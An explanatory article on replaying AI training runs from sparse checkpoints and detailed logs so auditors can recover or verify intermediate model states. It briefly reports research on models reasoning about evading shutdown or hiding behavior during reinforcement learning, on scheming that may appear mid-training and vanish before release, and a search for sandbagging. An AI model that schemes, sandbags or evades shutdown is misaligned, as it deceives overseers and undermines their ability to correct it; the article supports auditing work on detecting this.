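# Deterministic replay of training runs as a substitute for storing every checkpoint

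## What does it mean to replay a training run instead of storing every checkpoint?

Deterministic replay of a training run means recomputing part of an AI model's training from saved records to recover the exact state the model had at a particular step. Developers of large models save the complete state to disk only occasionally, because each copy takes up a lot of space. Between saves, each training step overwrites the previous state in memory. If the developer also keeps the order of the training data, the random seeds, the code and the configuration, it can in principle rerun the same steps from an earlier saved state. This matters mainly for auditing, because an auditor may ask, long after training has ended, for the model's state at a step that nobody saved.

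### What happens in a training step

A language model has billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts in many small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a batch, which is a small set of examples. It then computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were, and the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change with each weight. A procedure called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. In the first long phase of training, the batches come from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model first produces its own text and actions, called rollouts, which the program scores and uses to train the model.

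The simplest optimizer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Developers of large models mostly use optimizers with a memory. One common kind keeps a running total *m* of past gradients, in which older gradients gradually fade, and moves the weight *w* along that total:

new *m* = 0.9 × old *m* + gradient
new *w* = old *w* − 0.1 × new *m*

Suppose a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 0.2 and its momentum *m* is 1.0. The update changes *m* to 1.1 and the weight to 0.39. If you saved only the weight, you have to restart with *m* at zero, and the same batch then changes the weight to 0.48. The next gradient is also computed from a different weight, so the two runs keep diverging. A real optimizer such as AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, which together with a step counter make up the optimizer state.

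The next step also depends on which examples come next and, because the size of the updates usually follows a schedule, on how far along that schedule the run is. It also depends on pseudo-random numbers, which the program uses, for instance, to shuffle the data or switch off random parts of the network. A generator derives the whole sequence of these numbers from a starting value called a seed.

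In their paper on *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe training as a chain of transitions. Step i takes the complete state after the previous step, S(i−1), and a batch of data, x(i), and yields the new state, S(i). A full-state checkpoint is a saved copy of S. A weights-only snapshot is enough to run and test the model, but not to continue its training exactly. Xia and colleagues warn that a run restarted without the rest of the state can diverge from the original even when the weights look plausible.

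It is easy to leave something out of a checkpoint by accident. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight Logging for Model Training*, give the example of a script whose checkpoints hold the model and the optimizer but not the object that controls the learning-rate schedule. Loading the checkpoint from epoch 24 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) does not restore the schedule. Their workaround is to start the script from the beginning, load the stored result of each epoch instead of computing it, and run the remaining code, which includes the schedule and takes little compute, as normal until the script reaches epoch 24.

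### Sparse checkpoints and step 137

Suppose a developer trains a model for 200 steps and keeps full-state checkpoints at steps 0, 100 and 200. If an auditor wants the model at step 137, the developer restores the checkpoint from step 100 and reruns training on the recorded batches for steps 101 to 137 in their original order. If every step runs as it did the first time, the machine then holds the state from step 137, after 37 steps of work instead of the 137 needed from step 0.

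The replay interval here is 100 steps, so no state is more than 99 steps past a checkpoint, and recovering a randomly chosen step takes about 50 steps of recomputation on average. A longer interval saves disk space but increases the average recomputation per request.

Garcia and colleagues borrow terms from database engineering to distinguish recovering a past state physically, by reading it from disk, from recovering it logically, by computing it again. Sparse checkpoints combine the two methods. They also let replay run in parallel, since each interval starts from its own checkpoint. One set of machines can replay steps 1 to 100 while another replays steps 101 to 200.

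### Why auditors want weights from the middle of a run

One reason to examine intermediate checkpoints is to find out when a capability or behavior appeared. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ran the same 76 test tasks on 16 published checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think. The tasks test whether the model reasons about things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behavior. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, but before reinforcement learning, 25.0% of its responses showed such reasoning. The share rose to 46.1% near step 200 of reinforcement learning and fell to 11.8% in the final model. Testing only before and after reinforcement learning would have shown just the decline from 25.0% to 11.8%.

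More closely spaced checkpoints would make the same data easier to interpret, because the peak rests on one checkpoint. Its neighbors at steps 175 and 275 scored 34.2% and 38.2%, a single task changes the score by 1.3 points, and the two AI judges that graded the answers agreed on only 55% of them at step 200. The behavior may have jumped briefly, or the figure may be mostly noise. Weights from steps 190 and 210 would help determine which, and a developer that had not saved them could get them only by replay.

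Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the general case for examining intermediate checkpoints. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend while hiding the fact. It expects that scheming may surface partway through training and then disappear from view before release. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this, but thinks scheming is likely to be substantially easier to detect during training than in the finished model. It also suggests a modest first exercise, in which the developer and evaluator pick two checkpoints that are close together but behave very differently, and examine only the training data between them. Replay would let them narrow that stretch further, to a single training step if necessary.

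Developers already compare checkpoints in some cases. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a search for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). The search covered a sample of 1,000 transcripts, including some from two partially trained snapshots, and staff manually reviewed cases where scores had dropped a lot between earlier and later checkpoints. They found no explicit sandbagging.

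The other main reason to replay a run is to check what a developer says about its training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information, and includes training processes in what an auditor should see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company could cross-check its training practices instead of relying on the documents it chooses to share. A developer might state that it trained on a certain dataset with a certain filter for a certain number of steps. Replaying a stretch of the run directly tests that statement, at least for that stretch. It cannot rule out that the company also trained another model it did not mention.

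### Same recipe, same bits

Whether a replay returns the same state depends on arithmetic as well as good records. Computers round almost every result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which describes an openly released model built so that outsiders can recheck any training step, distinguishes two properties that people often confuse. Run-to-run determinism means that a computation gives the same bits every time on the same hardware with the same software. Cross-hardware reproducibility means that it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as two models of graphics processor, which a computation with run-to-run determinism may not do.

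A bitwise replay reproduces the original weights exactly, bit for bit. An auditor with the same kind of machine and the same software needs only run-to-run determinism for this; an auditor with different equipment also needs cross-hardware reproducibility. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using matching hardware, and every step was bit-identical. An approximate replay follows the same recipe but ends with slightly or substantially different weights. It may still be adequate for a behavioral test, depending on how far it is from the original.

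One practical advantage of bitwise equality is that a hash can confirm it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore commit to a record by handing over or publishing its hash early. The developer can keep the record private for now, but any later change to it will show up as a mismatch with the hash. Hashes can't show that two files are nearly identical, so weights that differ only in the last digit of one number fail the comparison just as weights from another model would.

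### Regenerating a state and verifying a transition

"Replay" can mean either regenerating a training state or verifying one. Regenerating recreates a state that nobody saved, such as step 137 in the example, to obtain its weights for study. Verifying checks whether one recorded state really followed from the recorded state before it.

The step 200 checkpoint is on disk, so regenerating it takes no work, but verifying it takes 100 steps of training. The auditor restores the step 100 checkpoint, runs forward to step 200 and compares the result with the stored checkpoint.

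No checkpoint was stored at step 137, so the developer has no copy to compare with the replayed state. The developer can continue the replay for another 63 steps and check whether it reaches the stored state of step 200. Alternatively, if the developer hashed the state at every step of the original run, as the ReplayAudit design requires, it can hash the replayed state and compare the result with the hash recorded at step 137. In the fine-tuning runs of Xia and colleagues, which trained only a small set of added weights, this hashing lengthened each step by at most 0.74%.

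The two jobs also require different amounts of trust. Flor, Garcia and colleagues' software, regenerates past states for developers who want to understand their own runs. It compares the loss and accuracy from the replay with the original log and warns the user if they differ, which catches mistakes but would not stop someone who had forged the log. ReplayAudit assumes that the company doing the training may lie. In one trial, researchers falsified the record of step 35 in a 100-step run, listing the size of the weight change as zero. The verifier recomputed the step, got about 0.085 and rejected the record.

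An auditor who only regenerates weights has to trust the records. If the developer has altered the list of batches, the replay will produce weights from a run that never took place. Verification is also limited, because it covers only the replayed interval. If someone tampered with the weights before step 100, every step from 101 to 200 could still be computed correctly from the corrupted weights.

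### Where the idea comes from

Programmers have long used record and replay to find bugs that show up only once in many runs. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a Mozilla tool that draws a boundary around a program and records whatever crosses it, chiefly the operating system's responses and the timing of interruptions. Everything inside the boundary can be run again because processors are mostly deterministic. To keep threads from racing one another, rr runs only one at a time. This slows programs with little parallelism by less than a factor of two, but it slows highly parallel ones far more, which rules rr out for a training cluster. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues also assume that the recorded program is not trying to subvert the recording.

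Garcia and colleagues applied the approach to model training in 2020. They built Flor to let developers log very little during a run, add logging statements afterwards, and replay only the parts needed to answer a new question. On eight training workloads, Flor kept recording overhead below a preset limit of 6.67% of training time. Replay was 7 to 1,123 times faster than retraining when developers needed only values from the end of an epoch, because Flor could load stored results and skip the computation. Flor had to recompute the steps to recover values from inside an epoch.

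Free-software projects use a similar practice, called reproducible builds, for a purpose closer to auditing. Anyone who builds from the same declared source code and tools gets a bit-identical program, so they can check whether a compromised server has inserted something into the published version. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that AI models need the same, because no one can verify from released weights alone that the claimed training produced them.

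The proposal to make training checkable in this way dates from *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, May 2020), written at Germany's federal office for information security. The paper addresses poisoning, an attack in which someone slips crafted examples into the training data. The developer gathers the initial weights, the training settings, the random seeds, a hash of every data item and the indices of the items used at each step. It then arranges these in a hash tree, where each node holds the hash of the nodes below it, and signs the single hash at the top. The signature commits the developer to the entire record, and the developer can later reveal any one part and prove that it belongs to the tree without revealing the rest. A verifier with the full record reruns the training and checks that it ends at the delivered weights.

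Since a complete rerun often takes too much computation, Berghoff added a partial version. The developer includes intermediate checkpoints in the tree, with the optimizer's running averages where the method uses them, and the verifier picks some transitions between checkpoints to recompute. The choice has to stay secret until the record is signed. Proof-of-learning, a better-known scheme from 2021, works similarly. A partial check has a real chance of missing falsified transitions. If an attacker has falsified five of 2,500 transitions, a verifier who checks 50 will miss all five about 90% of the time. Reducing that to 5% means replaying about 1,130 transitions, nearly half the run. Berghoff also points out that an attacker can hide a large amount of poisoned training in an ordinary-looking transition by misstating how many steps it contained, and that only recomputing that transition is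 sure to expose this. A successful check shows that the developer used the data it declared, but not that the data were harmless.

The scheme rests on the premise that the contents of the tree fully determine the result of training. Berghoff's list includes the architecture, the loss function, the optimizer, the seeds and the other settings, but not the hardware, the library versions or the order in which parallel processors add numbers. An honest developer and an honest verifier could therefore follow the same list and get different weights, and a strict comparison of hashes would then wrongly count against the developer.

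## What must be recorded so that a training step can be replayed exactly?

A replay record has to cover everything that can change the result of a step, which is more than the seeds, settings and data on Berghoff's list. In the notation of Xia and colleagues, a step is a function:

T(i): (S(i−1), x(i)) → S(i)

T(i) is the computation that turns the old state and the batch into the new state. It includes the training code, its settings, the compiled routines that do the arithmetic, and how the work is split among processors. The notation includes the step number i because a developer can change any of these during a run.

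### The saved state

Besides the weights and the optimizer state, a ReplayAudit checkpoint holds the schedule position, the state of the random-number generators and the data cursor, which marks how far the run has read into its data. If one of these is missing, the replay will usually still run without an error message.

Even rounding the saved numbers makes a replay inexact. Open-1B stores its weights in a 16-bit format but AdamW's two running averages in 32 bits, and Donaghy and colleagues save and hash the averages in 32 bits. Saving them in 16 bits would make the checkpoint about 40% smaller, but the next update would start from slightly different averages.

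The step counter looks like bookkeeping, but AdamW uses it in its arithmetic. Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small early in training, so AdamW divides them by a correction that depends on the step count t. With Open-1B's settings, and leaving out weight decay, the update is:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × gradient
v = 0.95 × old v + 0.05 × gradient²
new w = old w − learning rate × [m / (1 − 0.9^t)] / √[v / (1 − 0.95^t)]

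Adam's bias corrections to m and v, its running averages of the gradient and squared gradient, are practically 1 after a few hundred steps with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. If a replay restores m and v but resets the step counter, the next step uses t = 1, which multiplies m by 10 and v by 20 and makes the update 10/√20, or about 2.2, times too large. If the checkpoint also lacks m and v, the formula reduces to the gradient divided by its own size, and every weight moves by the full learning rate however small its gradient is.

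Losing the position in the learning-rate schedule also changes the size of the update. Open-1B's learning rate rises to 0.00045 over 667 steps and then declines along a cosine curve, so a replay that restarted the schedule would begin at about 1/667 of the peak. The schedule counts tokens (the word pieces a language model reads) instead of steps because the batch size grows twice during the run. Multiplying the final step number by the main batch size would give 382 billion tokens, but the run consumed 400 billion.

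### Code, kernels and parallel layout

A commit identifier, the hash that version-control software gives each version of a program, identifies the developer's own code but not the libraries it depends on, which can change quickly. Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) reports that the laboratory merged changes from TorchTitan, an open-source training program, into its own variant 46 times in seven weeks. Any of these merges could have changed the random numbers. Before accepting one, the team runs 50 training steps and checks that the loss, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the peak memory use exactly match a baseline. If they don't, the team searches for the change responsible. This is a sensible screening test, but weaker than comparing hashes of the full state. The laboratory also advises pinning the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the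 list of data files, since downloading the same web pages again can give different text.

The libraries call kernels, the compiled routines that carry out single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU). Software often has several kernels for the same operation and picks one while running, and mathematically equivalent kernels can round differently. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) describes a useful way to record the choice. Its reinforcement learning software uses an "execution contract" that lists the kernel for each part of the model, with its version, the GPU architecture, the number format for running sums and the number of pieces into which the kernel splits a sum. The contract also lists the parallel layouts that leave the result unchanged, and the software rejects any other. One hash covers every choice that can affect the numbers. A separate hash, which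 doesn't have to match, covers settings that cannot affect them, such as memory sizes.

Jiang wrote the contract to make two programs agree on token probabilities, so it covers only the forward pass, the computation from input to prediction. A training log must also record the kernels used for the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and for the optimizer. It must also include choices that an ordinary list of training settings would omit. For example, to make reinforcement learning repeatable, vLLM's *Reproducibility* tells users to uninstall one version of an attention library and set three environment variables, one of which fixes the pattern in which GPUs exchange partial sums.

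The record must include the parallel layout even if the auditor uses a different machine. Open-1B trained on 48 GPUs, and one device can replay a step by doing each GPU's work in turn. To add the gradients in the original groups, the device needs four numbers: the total number of workers (48), the number of workers per machine (8), the number of machines (6), and the number of small batches each worker processed before sharing its result (6 for most of the run).

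### Data order

Ordinary data loaders often cause trouble because their batches depend on the number of GPUs. Suppose a loader splits a shuffled list of 16 examples equally among the GPUs, and training uses four examples per step. With two GPUs, one holds examples 1 to 8 and the other 9 to 16, so the first batch is 1, 2, 9 and 10. With four GPUs, the first batch is 1, 5, 9 and 13. The batches differ even though the seed, the list and the batch size are the same.

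Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining the order of the data before any GPU is involved. Three pseudo-random generators determine Open-1B's stream:

- A generator seeded only with the run's seed picks which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document.
- For each source, a generator seeded with the run's seed, a hash of the source's name and the epoch number shuffles the source's files.
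- Within each file, a generator that also takes the file into its seed shuffles the documents.

The program joins the chosen documents end to end, with a separator after each, and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. Each window provides 4,096 inputs and 4,096 targets, since the target for each token is the token after it. The program assigns a fixed range of windows to each step before distributing them among the workers. With R workers, window number m goes to worker m mod R, the remainder after dividing m by R. Window 75 goes to worker 27 in a cluster of 48 and to worker 3 in a cluster of 24, but it belongs to the same step in both. If the small batches in a step don't divide evenly among the workers, some workers will sit idle. The main phase had 288 small batches per step, which divide evenly among 48 or 24 GPUs but not 64.

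For a stream that mixes several sources and packs their documents into windows, the data cursor holds the count of documents taken from each source, each source's epoch, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the tokens left over after the last complete window. If the leftover tokens are missing, every later window starts at the wrong place.

PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) compares a standard data loader with Zephon, a loader released for TorchTitan in October 2026. Zephon's developers trained a model with one billion parameters on 16 GPUs, saved it at step 150 and resumed on 8, 32 and 64 GPUs. Each resumed run had its own loss curve with the standard loader, but with Zephon the curves coincided and the hash of every batch matched the original run. When they trained the model from scratch on 20 billion tokens with different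 numbers of GPUs, scores on one group of benchmarks varied by up to 0.82 points with the standard loader and by 0.05 with Zephon. The small remaining spread probably comes from arithmetic, because changing the number of GPUs also changes how sums are grouped. MosaicML's *Elastic Determinism* describes an earlier loader that allows a run to move from 24 GPUs to 16 and then 48 with the same loss curve.

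Zephon tokenizes, mixes and packs the text during training, so there is no prepared copy of the batches on disk. This saves storage, but a replay needs the original text and the exact tokenizer and packing code. If the developer has since had to delete some of the text, the replay cannot rebuild the batches that contained it, even with a perfect record of the text's order.

### Random numbers

Setting a seed does not always fix the random numbers a program uses. Two papers from 2022 addressed this problem for smaller models. In one of them, *Checkpointing and Deterministic Training for Deep Learning*, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier twice with the same seed. The two models were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but on images altered to fool them, one scored 28% and the other 48%. The models differed because several threads shared one random number generator, so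 the numbers each thread received depended on the order in which the threads drew them. The researchers' tool, DETrain, gives consistent numbers under parallel execution and works out which variables a checkpoint must contain. It rebuilds variables that are too large to save, such as a shuffled dataset, by running the training loop from the start with only the shuffling switched on, much as Garcia and colleagues rebuilt the learning-rate schedule.

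Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, recorded randomness instead of fixing it in advance. Huawei engineers had told them they disliked preset seeds, partly because varied runs expose more bugs. Their software therefore intercepts the program's requests to the operating system for random values, saves the values and returns them during replay. Separate patches deal with variation from the hardware. The researchers reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model this way.

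For a large language model, a counter-based generator is the cleaner solution. An ordinary generator updates an internal state with each draw, so the thousandth number depends on the 999 draws before it and on which part of the GPU made them. A counter-based generator computes the number at position i directly from the seed and i:

random number = f(seed, i)

The number of processors sharing the work and the order in which they finish make no difference. There is also no running state to save, as long as the program derives each position from fixed values such as the step number and the index of the weight.

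This matters most for stochastic rounding, a common remedy for instability when training with low-precision numbers. If the available values are 2 and 3, stochastic rounding turns 2.3 into 2 with 70% probability and into 3 with 30% probability, so the rounding errors cancel out on average. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and small updates could disappear. Rounding every weight of a model the size of Open-1B at every step would take about 130 trillion random draws in total, far too many to log, and with an ordinary generator each draw could depend on how the GPU divided the work. Donaghy and colleagues consider stochastic rounding incompatible with bitwise replay unless a counter-based generator drives it. They avoided it in Open-1B and stabilized training by recalculating the spacing of the low-precision values from the weights at every step, which uses no randomness and takes about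 2% of the step time.

### Restarts, skipped steps and manual changes

Long runs are usually interrupted. Open-1B ran in seven segments because of engineering problems. Each new segment started from the latest checkpoint and repeated some of the previous segment's steps, and the developers compared the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that the restart had worked. A log therefore has to show where each segment begins and, if a repeated step came out differently, which version the rest of the run built on.

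Some changes to a training run are automatic. Open-1B's training program skipped five optimizer steps when the gradient norm exceeded 5. It did so twice, at step 1,782 (norm 5.78) and step 43,737 (norm 6.88), so the run skipped ten of its 80,957 steps. A bitwise replay doesn't need a separate record of these skips, because it computes the same norms and applies the same rule, but it does need the rule exactly as the code applied it. The highest norm of the run, 7.06 at step 247, did not cause a skip, presumably because the rule was not in force during the warmup. If a checkpoint falls in the middle of a skip, the saved state must also include the number of steps left to skip.

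Logging the outcome of an automatic rule is still worth the one bit it takes. An approximate replay could compute a norm of 4.999 where the original run computed 5.001, and then make five updates that the original run skipped.

A replay cannot reconstruct human decisions from the previous state. If an engineer lowers the learning rate, removes a data source or returns to an earlier checkpoint, the log must record the new value and the step at which the change took effect. Otherwise an honest developer may appear to have cheated. Xia and colleagues tested their audit on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In one simulated violation, the learning rate was four times too high at a few steps, and the audit rejected the record. It would reject an undocumented manual change for the same reason.

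In an earlier Open-1B run, the gradient norm began to rise slowly at around 116 billion tokens, and the developers found that one of their attention kernels was returning zero for part of the gradient. A developer who fixes a bug like this during a run has to keep the faulty code too, because the steps before the fix can be replayed only with the bug in place.

### Logging rollouts in reinforcement learning

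In reinforcement learning, the model produces the batch x(i) during training. One program, the sampler, generates the rollouts, and another, the trainer, computes the update. Repeating the sampling years later may be impossible, because the model may have used web pages, servers or other AI systems that have since changed or disappeared. It is safest to log the rollouts and treat them as data.

The log must contain every token in order, including what the tools returned, and mark which tokens the model wrote. It must also contain the rewards, because the scoring system might grade the same answer differently if it were run again. Rollouts finish at unpredictable times, so the log must also record which ones went into each batch.

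Many algorithms also need the probability that the sampler gave each token when it chose it. They weight the token by a ratio:

ratio = trainer's probability for the token ÷ sampler's probability for the token

If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.200 and the trainer now gives it 0.210, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.05. This ratio measures how much the model's probability for the token has changed since it generated the text. Some loss functions don't use the ratio, so replaying a training step with one of them doesn't require the sampling probabilities.

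The log has to keep the sampler's probabilities at full precision, because recomputing them afterwards is not accurate enough. In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard sampler and a standard trainer with identical weights on a 30-billion-parameter model. For a typical token, the difference between the two programs' probabilities was 65 to 96% as large as the change from a whole optimizer step. The researchers then took a system with no mismatch and changed a single number inside the model by the smallest possible amount, which brought back 69 to 91% of the usual difference on later tokens.

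The weight version matters because the sampler may lag behind the trainer. vLLM (2026) introduced an interface for its widely used sampling software that lets the trainer send new weights after each step or after several. Text in the batch for step 500 may therefore have been sampled with the weights from step 497. If the log lacks the sampling probabilities, the auditor has to recompute them with those older weights, and needs the version number to know which weights to recover.

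### Making the sampler and the trainer agree

Since 2025 several groups have made sampling repeatable, or made the sampler and the trainer produce identical probabilities, mainly to keep training stable. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, training with standard software collapsed, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2%. When the sampler and trainer matched, accuracy reached 36.7%. These were single runs, and Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps on another model. Developers may still adopt these methods for reasons unrelated to auditing.

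A sampler processes many requests at once, and the batch size affects the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported in September 2025 that one prompt could give up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials. The prompt always gave the same output when SGLang used kernels whose rounding does not depend on batch size and derived its random choices from a seeded hash function. Generation took 34% longer on average. Used with the training program slime, SGLang produced two reinforcement learning runs with identical curves. In November 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reported exact agreement between sampler and trainer on a small model, in a run that took 2.4 times as long as usual.

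Those kernels do not help when the sampler and the trainer split the model across different numbers of GPUs. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, arranged the additions in a fixed binary tree, so that one, two, four or eight GPUs all add the same pairs in the same order. This reduced the gap between sampler and trainer to zero, but generation took 22 to 63% longer. IsoExec uses a similar tree, and Jiang found that a complete training step took 25% longer.

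Zhu and colleagues' system, Unimatch, removed most of this slowdown. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, which only need to be placed side by side. Elsewhere, Unimatch converts partial results to integers before adding them, because the order of addition doesn't change an integer total. The sampler and trainer matched on all 16.6 billion tokens of a 300-step run, and a step took between 0.98 and 1.04 times as long as with standard software. However, the guarantee covers only the forward pass. Gradients still depend on how the trainer splits long texts among GPUs, so Unimatch alone does not make the weight updates repeatable.

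An update can be replayed from a complete rollout log even if the sampler and trainer give different results. The trainer reads the stored tokens, rewards and probabilities, so the sampler never has to run and only the trainer's computation has to be repeatable. Zhu and colleagues used stored responses in this way to compare the speed of different systems on the same text.

Exact agreement between sampler and trainer is more useful when the log is incomplete or the auditor doubts it. An auditor with the right weights can run the logged tokens through the model once and compare the resulting probabilities with the logged ones. If sampler and trainer match bit for bit, any difference means that something in the record is wrong. Otherwise the auditor has to allow a margin of error and could miss small falsifications within it. Repeatable sampling could also save storage on tasks without tools,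 since the prompts and seeds would be enough to regenerate the text.

### A log entry for one step

The table shows what an entry for step 2,000 of a run like Open-1B might contain. It combines the fields of ReplayAudit's step record with the software and layout information described above. The window numbers follow from Open-1B's batch sizes.

| Field | Content | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Run specification | Hash of the settings, starting weights and list of data files | 32 |
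| Step and flags | Step 2,000; checkpoint saved; no skip, restart or manual change | 12 |
| State before | Hash of the full state after step 1,999 | 32 |
| State after | Hash of the full state after step 2,000 | 32 |
| Batch | Windows 1,814,400 to 1,815,551, with a hash of their tokens | 48 |
| Schedule | 7.43 billion tokens consumed so far; learning rate 0.00045 | 12 |
| Random numbers | Seed 42; positions follow from the step number | 8 |
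| Software | Hash of the code, libraries, environment variables and kernel list | 32 |
| Layout | 6 machines with 8 GPUs each; 6 small batches per GPU | 12 |
| Results | Loss, gradient norm and size of the weight change | 12 |
| Previous entry | Hash of the entry for step 1,999 | 32 |
| Salt | Random value that stops outsiders from guessing the contents from the entry's hash | 32 |

The record for each step takes 296 bytes, or about 24 megabytes for all 80,957 steps. Leaving out fields to save space would be a mistake. When Xia and colleagues removed the specification hash from their records, a dishonest company could swap the base model unnoticed, and without the batch hash it could train on undeclared data.

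The hashes take little space but are slow to compute. Donaghy and colleagues hashed Open-1B's full state at every step, which took about 6 of each step's 28 seconds, mainly because their program first copied the data out of GPU memory. They expect hashing on the GPU to remove nearly all of this delay. The developer also has to keep the code, libraries, tokenizer and text, because the entry holds only their hashes. Storing the tokens of each batch directly would take about 19 megabytes per step at four bytes per token, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a full-state checkpoint of Open-1B.

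Entries for reinforcement learning are much larger. The 300-step run by Zhu and colleagues produced about 55 million response tokens per step. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the responses take up roughly 440 megabytes per step and 133 gigabytes for the run, excluding prompts and tool outputs.

The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, or experts, in this case 8 of 128 in each of 48 layers. Some developers make the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts, which would make the log considerably larger because it has to include those choices. At one byte per expert, they would add 384 bytes per token, or about 21 gigabytes per step. If the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit, the developer can instead recompute the choices from the recorded weight version.

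## Can a large run be repeated bit for bit on the cluster that trained it?

A large run can be repeated bit for bit, at least for short stretches. Google and ByteDance rerun parts of their largest training jobs and get identical bits when the hardware is healthy. A complete log isn't enough to achieve this, because two runs with the same starting weights, seeds and data can still add numbers in different orders.

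### Why grouping changes a sum

Training programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps four decimal digits and rounds after every addition. It can add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 in two ways:

(1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1,000 + 0.4 = 1,000
1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1,000 + 0.8 = 1,001

In the first line, 1,000.4 rounds down to 1,000 twice, so both small numbers disappear. In the second line, the small numbers are added first, giving 0.8, which is large enough to round the total up. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that the grouping can change the result. The same thing happens in actual 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, where 16,777,216 + 1 + 1 comes to 16,777,216 or 16,777,218, depending on which addition comes first.

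The second result is closer to the true sum of 1,000.8, but a replay has to reproduce the original run's result, even if it is the less accurate one.

The rounding is deterministic, and results vary only when hardware timing determines the reduction order. A modern data-center GPU contains more than a hundred small processors, called streaming multiprocessors, which work at the same time and don't always finish in the same order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which discusses why language models give varying answers to the same prompt, calls this common explanation the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. In training, the problem arises mainly in the backward pass, where each gradient is a sum of contributions from many tokens and processors.

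### Fixing the reduction order

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek's remedies for nondeterminism in unusual detail. The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek wrote its own library of kernels to make training reproducible and to give each token bitwise identical results in pretraining, later training and everyday use.

One of the problems was the backward pass of attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on information from earlier tokens. For every earlier token, the backward pass adds up a contribution from each later token that used it. Different multiprocessors handle the later tokens and add their results to the same place in memory. Conventional kernels do this with atomic additions, which let only one processor at a time update a number. This keeps contributions from being lost, but adds them in the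 order they arrive. If three processors contribute 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4 on the four-digit machine, the total is 1,000 when the large number arrives first and 1,001 when it arrives last.

DeepSeek gave each multiprocessor its own buffer and added the buffers in a fixed order. This takes extra memory and one more round of additions, but the result no longer depends on which multiprocessor finishes first. It still depends on how the work is divided among the multiprocessors, since that determines what goes into each buffer. ByteDance handles a similar problem in some of its simpler kernels by always assigning the same rows of data to the same multiprocessor.

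Matrix products can vary for a related reason. Each number in a matrix product is a long sum, which a GPU normally gives to one multiprocessor. When the result contains only a few numbers, this would leave most multiprocessors idle, so kernels often split each sum into pieces, a technique called split-k. A simple version combines the pieces in order of arrival, which can differ between runs. DeepSeek-V4 contains a multiplication with only 24 outputs, which needs split-k when batches are very small. DeepSeek's kernel stores each piece separately, and a second kernel adds the pieces in a fixed order.

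Elsewhere DeepSeek mostly stopped using split-k, although a replay would not have required that. A replayed step has the same batch size as the original, so it only needs kernels that are deterministic from run to run. DeepSeek also wanted batch invariance, which means a token gets the same result whatever else is in its batch. This is stricter, because a kernel can give the same bits every time for a batch of 8 and still round differently for a batch of 16.

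Mixture-of-experts models add another source of variation. Each token is sent to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and several GPUs may write to the same receiving buffer at once. If an expert receives tokens in the order A, B, C in one run and C, A, B in the next, it can still compute the same output for each token. But the gradient for the expert's weights is summed over all three tokens in a different order. DeepSeek works out the order of the tokens on each GPU before sending them, and reserves a separate part of the buffer for each sender. ByteDance also fixes the order in which it sends tokens to experts, and rewrote the kernels that collect the results.

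At the end of the backward pass, the GPUs add up their gradients across the whole cluster. Communication libraries can do this in several patterns. With four machines, one pattern passes a running total from machine to machine, which gives ((g1 + g2) + g3) + g4. Another adds pairs first, which gives (g1 + g2) + (g3 + g4). The library normally picks whichever pattern suits the network, so a failed network card can change the order of addition, and therefore the rounding, in the middle of a run. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same training configuration, run on five network layouts at ByteDance, produced different losses within 100 steps. ByteDance now locks the pattern and the number of parallel channels, and records the order of messages. This prevents the library from adapting when part of the network slows down or fails.

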